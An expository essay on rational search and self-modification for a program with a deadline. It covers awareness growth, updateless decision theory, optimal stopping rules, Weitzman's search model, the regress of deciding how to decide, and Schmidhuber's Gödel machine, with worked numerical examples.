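In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require keeping the ratios fixed. They distinguish two ways awareness can grow. In expansion, the agent finds that its list of possibilities was incomplete, as the program did with the disk. In refinement, it finds a new distinction that splits the old possibilities into finer ones. They give counterexamples to fixed ratios for each kind.

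In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. "They are just good friends" becomes more likely relative to "they are having an affair", although you had both explanations in mind from the start.

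Their example of refinement is a trip to the cinema. You know the film will be in French or German, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the language may be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

Steele and Stefánsson also mention nineteenth-century physicists, whose views on the speed of light changed once they learned of Einstein's special theory of relativity. This example is less clear than the surprise party, because the physicists changed their minds after both hearing of the theory and accepting it, and they may have accepted it because of new evidence.

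The program could easily face a case like the party. Suppose it blames its sorting routine because a timer shows that sorting takes most of its time. It then realises that the timer might be counting some of the planner's time as sorting time. The program has no new data, but the readings it already had are now weaker evidence against the sorting routine, so it would be wrong to keep its odds at two to one.

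Steele and Stefánsson consider three replies:

- After the discovery, the sentence "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition, so no old ratio has changed. They find this ad hoc, since from the agent's point of view it is the same hypothesis.
- The person at the cinema should have expected a thriller all along and is only correcting careless reasoning. They answer that the person had most of the materials for the inference but lacked a necessary link.
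- Two things happen in turn. Awareness grows with the ratios intact, and an ordinary change of belief follows. They object that the later change would be spontaneous, with nothing to prompt it.

They also test a weaker rule, which they call Awareness Rigidity:

$$P^+(A \mid T^*) = P(A)$$

Here $T^*$ is roughly the claim that one of the possibilities the agent previously had in mind is true. If the program supposes that the disk is not to blame, it should return to its old probabilities. In a refinement, $T^*$ covers every possibility, so the rule forbids any change to the old probabilities, and the cinema example counts against it too. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the rule holds for expansions. They think the difficulty arises because a discovery can alter how every old possibility relates to the others, so no clear line separates the beliefs it affects from those it does not.

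Others have tried to save or repair the rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to similar counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He separates awareness revision, in which the agent works out its new set of possibilities, from belief extension, in which it assigns probabilities to them. Rules such as reverse Bayesianism concern belief extension, and Roussos argues that stating them properly requires a theory of awareness revision. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out some states the agent had thought possible.

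Schipper shows that even a small doubt about an agent's starting beliefs can change the relative odds it acts on when its awareness grows. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a set of beliefs that makes two events equally likely and 10% confident in another that makes one event twice as likely as the other, and it acts on whichever set it trusts most. It then becomes aware of a new distinction. Reverse Bayesianism does not fix the new probabilities, so the trusted beliefs may have ten acceptable updates that share the 90% equally, at 9% each, while the other beliefs have only one, at 10%. The agent now acts on the beliefs it trusted less. An agent that averaged over its beliefs would avoid this, because each update preserves the odds in the beliefs it came from.

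Schipper nevertheless expects reverse Bayesianism to become more widely used, since economists can use it to derive results about how contracts change as people become aware of more. Keeping the old ratios is a sensible starting point for the program when a discovery doesn't affect the old possibilities. The program has to check this each time, and discoveries about its own reasoning or measurements are the most likely to affect everything else.

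### Making room for "something else"

Reverse Bayesianism covers what an agent should do after a discovery. To decide whether to search, the agent also has to account for possibilities it hasn't discovered yet. Karni and Vierø address this problem in *Awareness of Unawareness: A Theory of Decision Making in the Face of Ignorance* (2014).

A simple way to represent such awareness is to reserve some probability for possibilities the agent cannot yet describe. Philosophers call this a catch-all. In Schipper's example, an agent drawing balls from an urn expects red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and some new colour with probability 1/4. When it draws a green ball, it divides the last quarter between green and colours it has not yet seen, for example as 1/16 and 3/16. The probabilities of red and blue stay the same.

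The program could likewise keep 10% for causes of slowness that it has not considered. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose basing this figure on the agent's record, so an agent that has often overlooked things should expect to be overlooking something now. This is practical, but a new program has no record to use.

To justify a search, an agent needs a value for what it might find as well as a probability of finding it. Someone drawing from the urn at least knows that anything new will be a colour. But suppose a program reserves a 10% probability for "some change I have not thought of". It has little idea whether that change would make it gain a thousand points or lose everything. Calling the possibility "a better method I have not thought of" would assume that the change is an improvement.

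Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make full sense of a catch-all such as "none of the above". The phrase covers every possibility that is not on the agent's list, and the agent has no access to the complete set of possibilities. They admit that this objection may be too strong, since people hold beliefs about many things they cannot describe precisely. Their model allows an agent to use catch-alls but does not require it.

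In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls and argues that they allow ordinary Bayesianism to handle growing awareness. On this view, all growth in awareness is refinement. The agent could always refer to "something else" and has now learned to tell apart some of the things this covered. In *On Algebra Relativisation* (2024), a reply to Steele and Stefánsson, de Canson argues that tying an agent's possibilities to its state of awareness creates insurmountable difficulties, and proposes tying them to what the agent regards as possible.

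When deciding whether to search, the program can use a catch-all as a rough figure without settling the dispute over whether it refers to a well-defined set. But the program cannot use the catch-all to rank particular rewrites, because it contains none.

### Plans made before the discovery

Some decision theorists think an agent should sometimes ignore what it has learned and keep to a plan it would have made earlier. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. The rules reward Bob for giving his honest opinion, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

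If Alice sees a low card, she would like to show it, because Bob will then say 0 and she will lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high. Her average loss will be 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob will always say 1/2, and she will lose 25 cents every time. Before the deal, she would therefore choose never to show her card.

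Under updateless decision theory, Alice should follow this plan even after she has seen a low card. In general, an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have judged wisest to commit to. Demski and Garrabrant note that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. Alice's earlier self could, because there are only two cards, but an agent that thinks of new possibilities will reach situations for which its earlier self had no plan.

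At hour 0, the program could adopt a general rule such as "install any rewrite that will save more time than it takes to find and apply", which covers B without mentioning it. But this rule works only if the program already has the right way to measure a saving, and a later discovery, such as the fault in the timer, may show that it does not. The program could also decide at hour 0 to trust its later judgement about anything new, but it would then give up the fixed plan that made the theory useful to Alice.

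*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) compares two ways for a committed agent to respond to a possibility it had not considered. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities it should have had at the start, given everything it can now think of, and switches to the plan that would have been best under those probabilities.

Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or keep going. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but can predict perfectly how she will respond. The other driver will swerve if Alice is going to keep going whatever happens, so Alice commits to doing that.

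Now suppose the other driver keeps going, and Alice realises for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she thinks she should have given this a 20% chance from the start, a plan to keep going has an expected utility of −2 and a plan to swerve has −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, and in this example she does so whenever the chance of a crazy driver is above 10%.

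A normal driver can also exploit her open-mindedness by deliberately keeping going, knowing that this will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both follow the plan that is best under the agent's new probabilities and prevent this kind of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded rule that follows the best plan, and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

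Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) against trying to avoid the problem by having the earlier self give some probability to everything it could possibly meet. A very broad set of hypotheses will include absurd ones, such as a world in which lizards reward agents for behaving in particular ways elsewhere. An agent that learns in the usual way ignores the lizards once it has good evidence that it does not live in that world, but an updateless agent keeps giving them their original weight, so they may continue to influence what it does. A commenter objected that lizards rewarding an action could be balanced by others punishing it. Demski conceded that the original claim was too strong, but still expected a broad starting point to distort many decisions unless its designer had dealt with the problem.

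An open-minded agent might also modify itself to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only if open-mindedness takes more computation, if it expects open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or if others treat closed-minded agents better, for example because a fixed plan is easier to predict and so makes a more convincing threat. To judge these reasons, the agent needs beliefs about what it will believe after future discoveries. Their model does not yet include such beliefs.

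## Deciding how long to search

Each hour the program spends searching is an hour it can't spend on its job. If the job earns 10 points an hour, another hour of search is worthwhile only if the program expects it to bring in more than 10 extra points by the deadline.

### The price of an hour

Suppose one rewrite is left to find. It would add 1 point an hour, and the discovery probability is 2% for each hour of search. To keep the sums simple, suppose too that the program recognises the rewrite at once and installs it in no time. If the program has $h$ hours left and finds the rewrite during the next one, it earns an extra point in each of the $h-1$ hours after that. It should therefore search if

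$$0.02\,(h-1) > 10$$

which means if it has more than 501 hours left. At hour 0, the expected gain from an hour of search is almost 20 points. The program should search until it finds the rewrite or until about 500 hours remain, and then do its job. On average it will search for 50 hours and finish with about 10,450 points, compared with 10,000 if it never searches. The chance of reaching the 500-hour mark empty-handed is about 1 in 24,000.

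This rule works here even though it looks only one hour ahead and does not explicitly count the value of being able to search again later. The reason is clearest when working backwards from the end. With two hours left, searching is a bad use of either hour. With three hours left, the program will work for the last two, so it only has to choose what to do in the present hour, and the inequality determines that choice. The same reasoning carries back to hour 501. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a book chapter, proves more generally that the one-step rule is optimal if there is a last step and if, once the rule favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later step whatever happens.

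Without a deadline, the rule can fail badly. The chapter mentions endless problems in which one more step always looks worthwhile, so the searcher never stops and collects nothing. The procrastination paradox is a related danger in which an agent keeps leaving a task to its successors.

### When there may be nothing to find

Now suppose the program is only 80% sure that the rewrite exists. Each fruitless hour is weak evidence that it does not. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ such hours the probability that it exists is

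$$p_n = \frac{0.8 \times 0.98^n}{0.8 \times 0.98^n + 0.2}$$

The numerator is the probability that the rewrite exists and the program has missed it $n$ times. The denominator adds the 20% probability that no such rewrite exists. The expected gain from the next hour is $0.02\,p_n(999-n)$, which falls because each miss makes it less likely that the rewrite exists and because less time is left.

| Fruitless hours | Probability that the rewrite exists | Expected gain from the next hour (points) |
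|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 16.0 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 14.2 |
| 40 | 64.1% | 12.3 |
| 60 | 54.3% | 10.2 |
| 62 | 53.3% | Just under 10 |
| 80 | 44.3% | 8.1 |

The program should give up after 62 unsuccessful hours, when it still assigns a better than even chance to the rewrite existing. There is a 23% chance that it will miss a real improvement. Even so, its expected total is about 10,147 points. If it searched until 500 hours remained, regardless of its estimate, it would expect only about 9,360, which is worse than never searching. An algorithm such as URMAX, which explores until it has almost certainly missed nothing, suits an agent with unlimited time.

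How long a program should search depends heavily on the probability it starts with. At 50% it should not start searching, at 60% it should give up after 19 hours, at 90% after 98 hours, and at 99% after 202 hours.

There may also be several improvements to find, and the program may not know how many. *Stopping rules for proofreading* (2016) studies the same problem for misprints. Each reading of a manuscript costs money and catches each remaining misprint with some probability, and each misprint left at the end also costs money. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, the best plan is to fix the number of readings in advance, because the number of misprints caught gives no information about how many remain. A program would need to adjust this plan somewhat, because each improvement it installs raises its earnings and so makes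 the next hour of search more expensive.

### Weitzman's boxes

An agent often has several places to look. The program might study its sorting routine, its planner or the way it uses memory, and these options differ in the effort they take and in their prospects. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem in which a searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Each box $i$ contains an unknown reward $x_i$ and costs $c_i$ to open. Pandora may open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward.

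Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, $z_i$. This is the size of a sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening a box takes no time, $z_i$ solves

$$c_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(x_i - z_i,\, 0)\right]$$

She should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each box's reservation price depends only on that box, so she doesn't have to work through all the possible orders.

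The best option to try first may not be the one worth most on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Interest is 10% a period. If the firm could develop only one, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56, so the firm should try omega first. It can then skip alpha if omega succeeds and develop it if omega fails.

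For a box that contains a reward $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the reservation price is

$$z = R - \frac{c}{p}$$

In the running example, the average cost of finding the rewrite is $c/p = 10/0.02 = 500$ points. The reward is 1 point for each remaining hour, so searching beats going back to work only while about 500 hours or more remain, as before.

A reservation price doesn't depend on how bad a box's worst contents are, because Pandora can leave them in the box. This makes long shots attractive. A program has the same freedom only if it can examine a candidate safely. Weitzman notes that the discount factor in the full formula can also represent the chance that opening a box doesn't cause a disaster that ends the search and wipes out every reward. If each hour of search carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the program, it would do slightly better never to search, even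 if it were certain that the rewrite existed.

The rule assumes that Pandora knows how many boxes there are, what each costs to open and how likely each reward is. It also assumes that she learns nothing about the others from opening one. Weitzman notes that the model omits binding time limits and new opportunities that turn up at random, and warns that the rule "does not readily generalize". A deadline should push the searcher towards safer boxes. The program has a deadline, which is why it needed the separate argument from hour 501. Its boxes are also hours of search with known odds, rather than rewrites it could name.

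### Looking for more boxes

*Optimal Search and Discovery* (Greminger, 2019) extends Weitzman's model to a shopper who does not know all the products on sale. The shopper can buy a product already inspected, inspect one already discovered, or pay to discover more. Discovery has its own reservation price, which is the sure reward that would make the shopper indifferent between taking it and making one more discovery, with the option to inspect whatever turns up. The best policy is again to take the action with the highest reservation price.

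For the program, discovering could mean sketching a change, and inspecting could mean writing and testing the code. Ignoring the deadline, suppose a successful change is worth 600 points and the program can use only one. An hour of looking for ideas subtracts 10 points and has a 10% chance of producing a promising sketch. Developing the sketch subtracts 50 points and works half the time.

- A promising sketch has a reservation price of 600 − 50/0.5 = 500 points.
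- The discovery price $z$ solves $0.1 \times [0.5(600 - z) - 50] = 10$, which gives 300 points.

If the program already has a change worth 400 points, it should develop any promising sketch it has but should not look for new ones. It can determine this without being able to describe the next sketch.

The simple discovery price is right as long as the prospects of further discoveries stay the same or get worse. If a good find makes the shopper expect more good finds, the price leaves out part of the value of continuing to search. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) showed that reservation prices still work for many kinds of learning when the sources are known from the start. Greminger finds it hard to get a similar result when the shopper has to discover products before inspecting them.

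In *Searching for “Arms”* (2025), the economists Fershtman and Pavan model an agent that learns about each option gradually and revises its view of how well searching works. Each known option has an index, which is the best average payoff per period the agent can expect from it, with later periods counting for less. Searching also has an index, based on the results of past searches. The agent chooses the known option with the highest index, or searches if searching has a higher one. If searching stays as productive as before or becomes less so, the agent can treat the next search as its last when deciding whether to search. Fershtman and Pavan do not extend this shortcut to cases where searching becomes more productive.

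All these rules require the options to be independent, and rewrites often are not. A faster sorting routine is worth less once a new planner has removed most of the sorting. Fershtman and Pavan give an example in which an index fails because no single number for one of the options captures the best choice. One lever pays 1,000 the first time and after that always 1 or always 10, with even odds. Another lever must be set, on first use, to pay either 100 once or 11 every time. If later payoffs are discounted by a tenth per period, the agent should pull the first lever once, then set the second to pay 100 once if the first will keep paying 10, or 11 every time if the first will keep paying 1.

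### Improving the search itself

A program that can change its own code can also change how it searches. Suppose again that it knows the rewrite exists, but now it has only 400 hours left. An hour of search is worth 0.02 × 399, or about 8 points, which is less than the 10 points it would earn by working, so the program should go back to work and earn 4,000 points. Now suppose that five hours of work on its search method would double the discovery probability to 4%. The one-hour rule rejects this too, because the program would find nothing in the first of those hours. But after the upgrade it would need only about 25 hours on average to find the rewrite, and its expected total would be about 4,070 points.

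The one-hour rule fails here because searching becomes worthwhile again after the upgrade. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a simple example, in which stopping is worth 1 now, nothing after one step and 2 after two steps. A searcher who looks only one step ahead stops immediately and gets 1. The chapter also states that if looking some fixed number of steps ahead shows that continuing is worthwhile, then continuing is optimal, provided an optimal rule exists. A short-sighted searcher may therefore stop too early but never too late, so the program could check a few longer plans before giving up, such as "upgrade the search, then use it".

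Checking those plans also takes time. The program has to decide how many to compare and how carefully. It may be able to find a better way of comparing them, but it could also spend time choosing how to look for one, and so on. Economists and philosophers call this the regress problem. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes it as a series of decision problems for someone saving for retirement. $D_0$ contains the amounts the person could save, $D_1$ adds ways of deliberating about the amount, and $D_2$ adds ways of choosing how to deliberate. Any reason for replacing $D_0$ with $D_1$ also seems to be a reason for going on to $D_3$.

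### Lipman's fixed point

The economist Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asked whether a model could contain all these levels at once. In his example, a person can take \$100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and \$200 if it is not. The person can see the number but does not know whether it is prime. Lipman treats this as uncertainty about the state of the world, even though the answer is mathematically determined, and treats calculation as a way to reduce that uncertainty.

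He starts with a set of actions, $D_0$, and the agent's uncertainty about them, $S_0$. The set $D_1$ contains the original actions and every procedure that does some calculations about $S_0$ and then, if it ever stops calculating, picks one of the actions. The agent may be unsure how well these procedures work, so $S_1$ adds this new uncertainty, $D_2$ adds procedures for reducing it, and the construction continues. Lipman looks for a point at which it adds nothing more:

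$$D_\alpha = D(S_\alpha)$$

Here $D(S_\alpha)$ is the set of all procedures for dealing with the uncertainty $S_\alpha$. If the two sets are equal, every way of thinking further about the options is already one of the options.

Going through all the finite levels is generally not enough. A procedure that calculates something about level 0, then something about level 1, and so on without end uses every finite level, so it belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continues with the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. He proves that the construction eventually stops. Any one procedure can use only a limited number of levels, though that number may be infinite, and a long enough sequence of levels exceeds this limit for every procedure.

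A program with a deadline may not need the transfinite levels. Lipman shows that the finite levels suffice if the number of calculations in a procedure is limited and each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on a bounded number of levels.

The result depends on assumptions about how the agent sees its options. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken, and does not explain where they come from. He also assumes that adding procedures does not change how the agent sees its existing options. This is reasonable for him, because the economist adds the procedures while building the model and the agent discovers nothing. But a real program that discovers a fault in its timer may well see its old options differently.

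Lipman's proof answers the objection that it is incoherent to model a limited agent as choosing the best way to decide. But it gives the agent itself little help, because it does not show how to construct the final set, and any procedure in that set that stops calculating ends by choosing an action from $D_0$. If rewrite B was not in $D_0$ at the start, deliberation in the model cannot lead to B unless the modeller included a general action such as "install whatever the search finds".

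Thorstad also objects that deliberation takes much more effort at each higher level and its benefits soon shrink, so the problem at the top of Lipman's sequence is very different from any that a limited agent faces.

### Satisficing and metareasoning

Herbert Simon's alternative was satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. Thorstad's example is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under \$150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast.

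An agent without a list can follow this advice, since it only has to recognise a good enough option when one appears. The program might install the first rewrite that adds half a point an hour. In Weitzman's model, if all the boxes are alike, the best policy has exactly this form, with the reservation price as the aspiration level. But the program needs a way to set the level, and has to lower it or give up if nothing meets it. Satisficing can also rule out large improvements. For example, if the program also requires that a rewrite use no extra memory, it will reject one that doubles its speed but uses one more byte.

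The philosopher Jon Elster argued that satisficing ends the regress, because at some level the agent can simply do something good enough. Thorstad disagrees, because an agent can also deliberate about its aspiration level, when to adjust that level, and the order in which to examine options, which raises the same questions again.

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed an approach called metareasoning, in which a program treats each possible calculation as an action. The value of a calculation is how much it is expected to improve the program's next choice, minus what is lost by the delay. A chess program should examine another position only if the result might change its move. To reduce the computation needed to estimate these values, Russell and Wefald had the program assume it would act immediately after the calculation it was evaluating.

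The one-hour search rule is the same method with "search" as the calculation, and it also misses the value of work that brings benefits only after several steps. Of these approaches, it gives the most specific advice to an agent that can't list its options in advance. The agent needs to estimate how often its searches succeed and how much a success is worth, but it doesn't have to describe what it will find. It can base these estimates on its own record for familiar kinds of change, such as speeding up a routine, but for unfamiliar kinds they may be little better than guesses. Raising the starting probability from 60% to 90% moves the stopping point from 19 hours to 98.

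Thorstad answers the regress by assessing each level separately. An action is rational if it has the highest expected utility among the available actions, and a way of deliberating is rational if it has the highest expected utility among ways of deliberating, taking into account the time and effort it requires. The two verdicts can differ. Many people who hear that a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and that the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball, conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Thorstad argues that they may have been rational to rely on a quick method, because checking every quick answer would take too much time and effort, but that their conclusion is still irrational.

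On this view, an agent faces only the levels at which it can act, and each is an ordinary decision problem. The best response at a high level may be not to deliberate at all. With 400 hours left, for instance, the program could gain 70 points by upgrading its search. If it needed eight hours to work this out, it would lose 80 points by doing so, and it would be right to use the one-hour rule even though the rule leads it to skip a worthwhile upgrade.

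This lets the program use a stopping rule without first justifying it at every level. The rule itself, a limit on how long the program deliberates, still has to come from its designers or from its experience of similar decisions, because the program cannot determine beforehand that the comparison would be worth only 70 points. The program may later rewrite itself so that it can deliberate at a level where it previously had no choice, and then it will need a limit there too.

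## Adopting a rewrite proved better than further search

A stopping rule compares the estimated benefit of more searching with what the program could gain by going back to work. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes a similar comparison for each candidate rewrite it finds, but adopts one only after proving, from axioms about itself and its environment, that switching now has a higher expected utility than keeping its current code and continuing to search. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

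### The parts of the machine

The machine's software consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the processor. The solver deals with the environment and can be any program, such as the one that earns 10 points an hour in the running example. The searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making. A rewrite may change either program or both. Only a few parts of memory, such as the clock and the incoming data, are reserved for the hardware.

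Schmidhuber usually takes the machine's utility to be the total reward it can expect in the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the full contents of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $T$ is the machine's last step, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over what the environment may do. The sum covers every remaining step, including those the machine spends looking for proofs. A designer could choose a different utility function, such as the reward in the worst case, as long as the formal language can express it.

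The searcher starts with six kinds of axioms.

| Axioms | What they describe | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | Adding two numbers takes one cycle |
| Reward | What inputs are worth and what actions cost | A finished task adds a point |
| Environment | How the world may respond | A new task arrives as soon as the last one is finished |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of bits | The rule for calculating an average |
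| Initial state | The memory at the start, including the software | The program's full code |
| Utility | The overall goal | The number of points at hour 1,000 |

The software can contain a description of itself by the same method as a quine, the kind of program that prints its own code.

The searcher has a small set of instructions for writing proofs. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, or delete a line to save memory. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow from the axioms or from what the machine has observed, so the machine never has to check a finished proof for mistakes. Another instruction records an observation by copying part of the machine's current memory into the proof as a timestamped fact. This lets the machine run a calculation and use the answer, which is sometimes quicker than proving what the answer must be. The instruction has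 no effect on values that would change while being read, such as the pointer to the current instruction.

While it works on a proof, the searcher also writes the candidate, a program called *switchprog* that would carry out the rewrite. An instruction called *check* acts as the verifier, which checks a candidate before the agent adopts it. If no candidate passes, the machine follows its fallback policy and keeps running its present code.

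### The target theorem

A candidate passes when the last line of the proof has this form:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If *check* sets it to 1, *switchprog* takes control and may rewrite all the software. The symbol $\oplus$ means the same state, except with the switchbit set to the value shown. The left side is therefore the expected utility of running *switchprog* at time $t_1$, and the right side is the expected utility of not running it.

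The theorem refers to a particular time, $t_1$, because proofs take time to find and check, and a rewrite worth installing at hour 100 may not be worth installing at hour 990. If $t_1$ is too close, *check* does nothing and the search continues. Otherwise, *check* sets the switchbit, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands over control.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with $\ge$ in place of $>$, under which the machine adopts any change it can prove will not make things worse.

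### How two options cover all the others

Although the formula compares one candidate with only one alternative, it is not a rule for taking the first improvement found. With the switchbit at 0, the machine keeps running its present code, including the searcher. The right side therefore already counts whatever the searcher would find and adopt later.

Suppose the program with 1,000 hours has the code for rewrite A at hour 100. A takes 5 hours to apply and raises the program's earnings to 11 points an hour. The job and the search each get half the processing time, so the program earns 5 points an hour while it searches. For simplicity, suppose also that installing a rewrite ends the search. Switching to A would then earn 895 × 11 = 9,845 points in the remaining 900 hours.

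Suppose also that if the program keeps searching, it will find and adopt rewrite B after $x$ more hours. B takes 50 hours to apply and raises earnings to 12 points an hour, so waiting would earn

$$5x + 12(850 - x) = 10{,}200 - 7x$$

If B is 20 hours away, waiting is worth 10,060 points and the target theorem for A is false. If B is 100 hours away, waiting is worth 9,500 points, and the program should install A if it can prove the theorem. The theorem becomes true when B is more than about 51 hours away. The proof has to show that further searching is worth less than 9,845 points, whatever the search would find, but it does not have to mention B.

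Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem applies to any utility function that the formal language can express, provided that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Under these conditions, whenever the machine changes itself after proving a target theorem, running the present *switchprog* has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is short:

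1. If the switchbit stays at 0, the machine keeps searching. The right side of the target theorem is the expected utility of doing so, including the effects of every later *switchprog* that the searcher would produce and run.
2. Suppose that waiting were at least as good as switching now. The right side would then be at least as large as the left, and the target theorem would be false.
3. The machine has proved the target theorem, so it is true, and switching now is better than waiting.

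The last step requires the axioms to be true as well as consistent, because otherwise the guarantee doesn't apply to the real world. Consistent axioms can still be false, for example if they put rewrite A's speed at 11 points an hour when it really earns 8. The machine could then prove a target theorem that is false of the actual hardware.

The same argument covers changes that the successor will make to itself, because a proof that switching is better accounts for the successor's whole future, including its later rewrites and how it finds them. Schmidhuber writes that all the "meta-levels" collapse into one. The machine needs only one kind of proof for a change to its solver, its searcher or its way of improving the searcher, so it avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. Löb's theorem raises a separate difficulty about whether the machine can rely on its successors' proofs.

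### Rewrites that are easy to prove

Schmidhuber gives doubling the speed of a subroutine as an example of a change that is easy to prove worthwhile. In the running example, the searcher uses 30 minutes of processing time an hour. If one subroutine takes up a tenth of this, doubling its speed frees 1.5 minutes an hour. The program can use them for its job and earn an extra 0.25 points an hour, or about 225 points if the search goes on for 900 hours. Suppose the change takes five minutes to install. The new searcher goes through the same proofs in the same order, so it finds whatever the old one would have found, about five minutes later. The program only has to prove that this delay will not lose it more points than the change gains.

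Rewrite A is harder to justify because it ends the search, so the program must bound what the search could still have found. A candidate that installs A but leaves the searcher running gives up much less. Schmidhuber likewise expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones. He describes an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave the details for later.

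He also describes a case in which a drastic change is easy to prove worthwhile. The machine starts with AIXI(t,l), a computable relative of AIXI that goes through all proofs up to a certain length before it does anything. The machine gets a reward every time it presses a lever. If the axioms include this fact, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the long preparation and press the lever. If pressing the lever is all that will ever matter, the machine may also delete its proof searcher.

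A Gödel machine could make other kinds of change as well:

- It could give the searcher a larger or smaller share of the processing time.
- It could carry out experiments to learn about its environment.
- It could spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware.
- It could change its utility function, but only if its present utility function favours the change.

### Sharing time among proof techniques

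The searcher still has to find the proofs. The time needed to go through all possible proofs in order of length grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead goes through *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. This helps because some long proofs follow a regular pattern that a short program can produce.

The method is a version of universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all possible programs, gives each a share of the time, and checks what they produce. It could not test rewrites directly, because fully testing a rewrite's lifetime performance would take the whole lifetime. Proofs are quick to check, so the machine can search for a proof about the rewrite instead.

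Each technique $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$, which sets its share of the search time. If the language has $K$ instructions and the technique is $l(w)$ instructions long, one choice is $P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$, which favours short techniques. No complete technique is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The search runs in phases $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ In phase $i$, the searcher takes each technique with a probability of at least $2^{-i}$, runs it from the start for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, and undoes its temporary work before going on to the next.

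| Phase | Most steps in the phase | Steps if $P(w) = 1/2$ | Steps if $P(w) = 1/4$ | Steps if $P(w) = 1/8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 128 |

Suppose a technique with probability 1/8 needs 100 steps to prove a target theorem. It gets only 64 steps in phase 9 but 128 in phase 10, so it succeeds then. By the end of phase 10, the whole search has taken at most 2,046 steps.

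In general, if a technique needs $f$ steps on its own, it succeeds in the first phase for which $2^i P(w) \ge f$. Each phase is twice as long as the one before, so the search takes fewer than

$$\frac{4f}{P(w)}$$

steps in all. The factor $1/P(w)$ depends on the technique but not on the difficulty of the theorem. Computer scientists often ignore such constant factors when they compare algorithms, using what they call O() notation, and by that standard the search is as fast as the best technique.

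However, the constant can be enormous. With 16 possible instructions, a technique of 10 instructions has a probability of $16^{-10}$, or about one in a trillion. If the technique needs 1,000 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second could run it in a millionth of a second. But the search might take about 625 hours to reach and finish the phase in which it succeeds. With one more instruction, the search might take about 10,000 hours, and the program has only 1,000.

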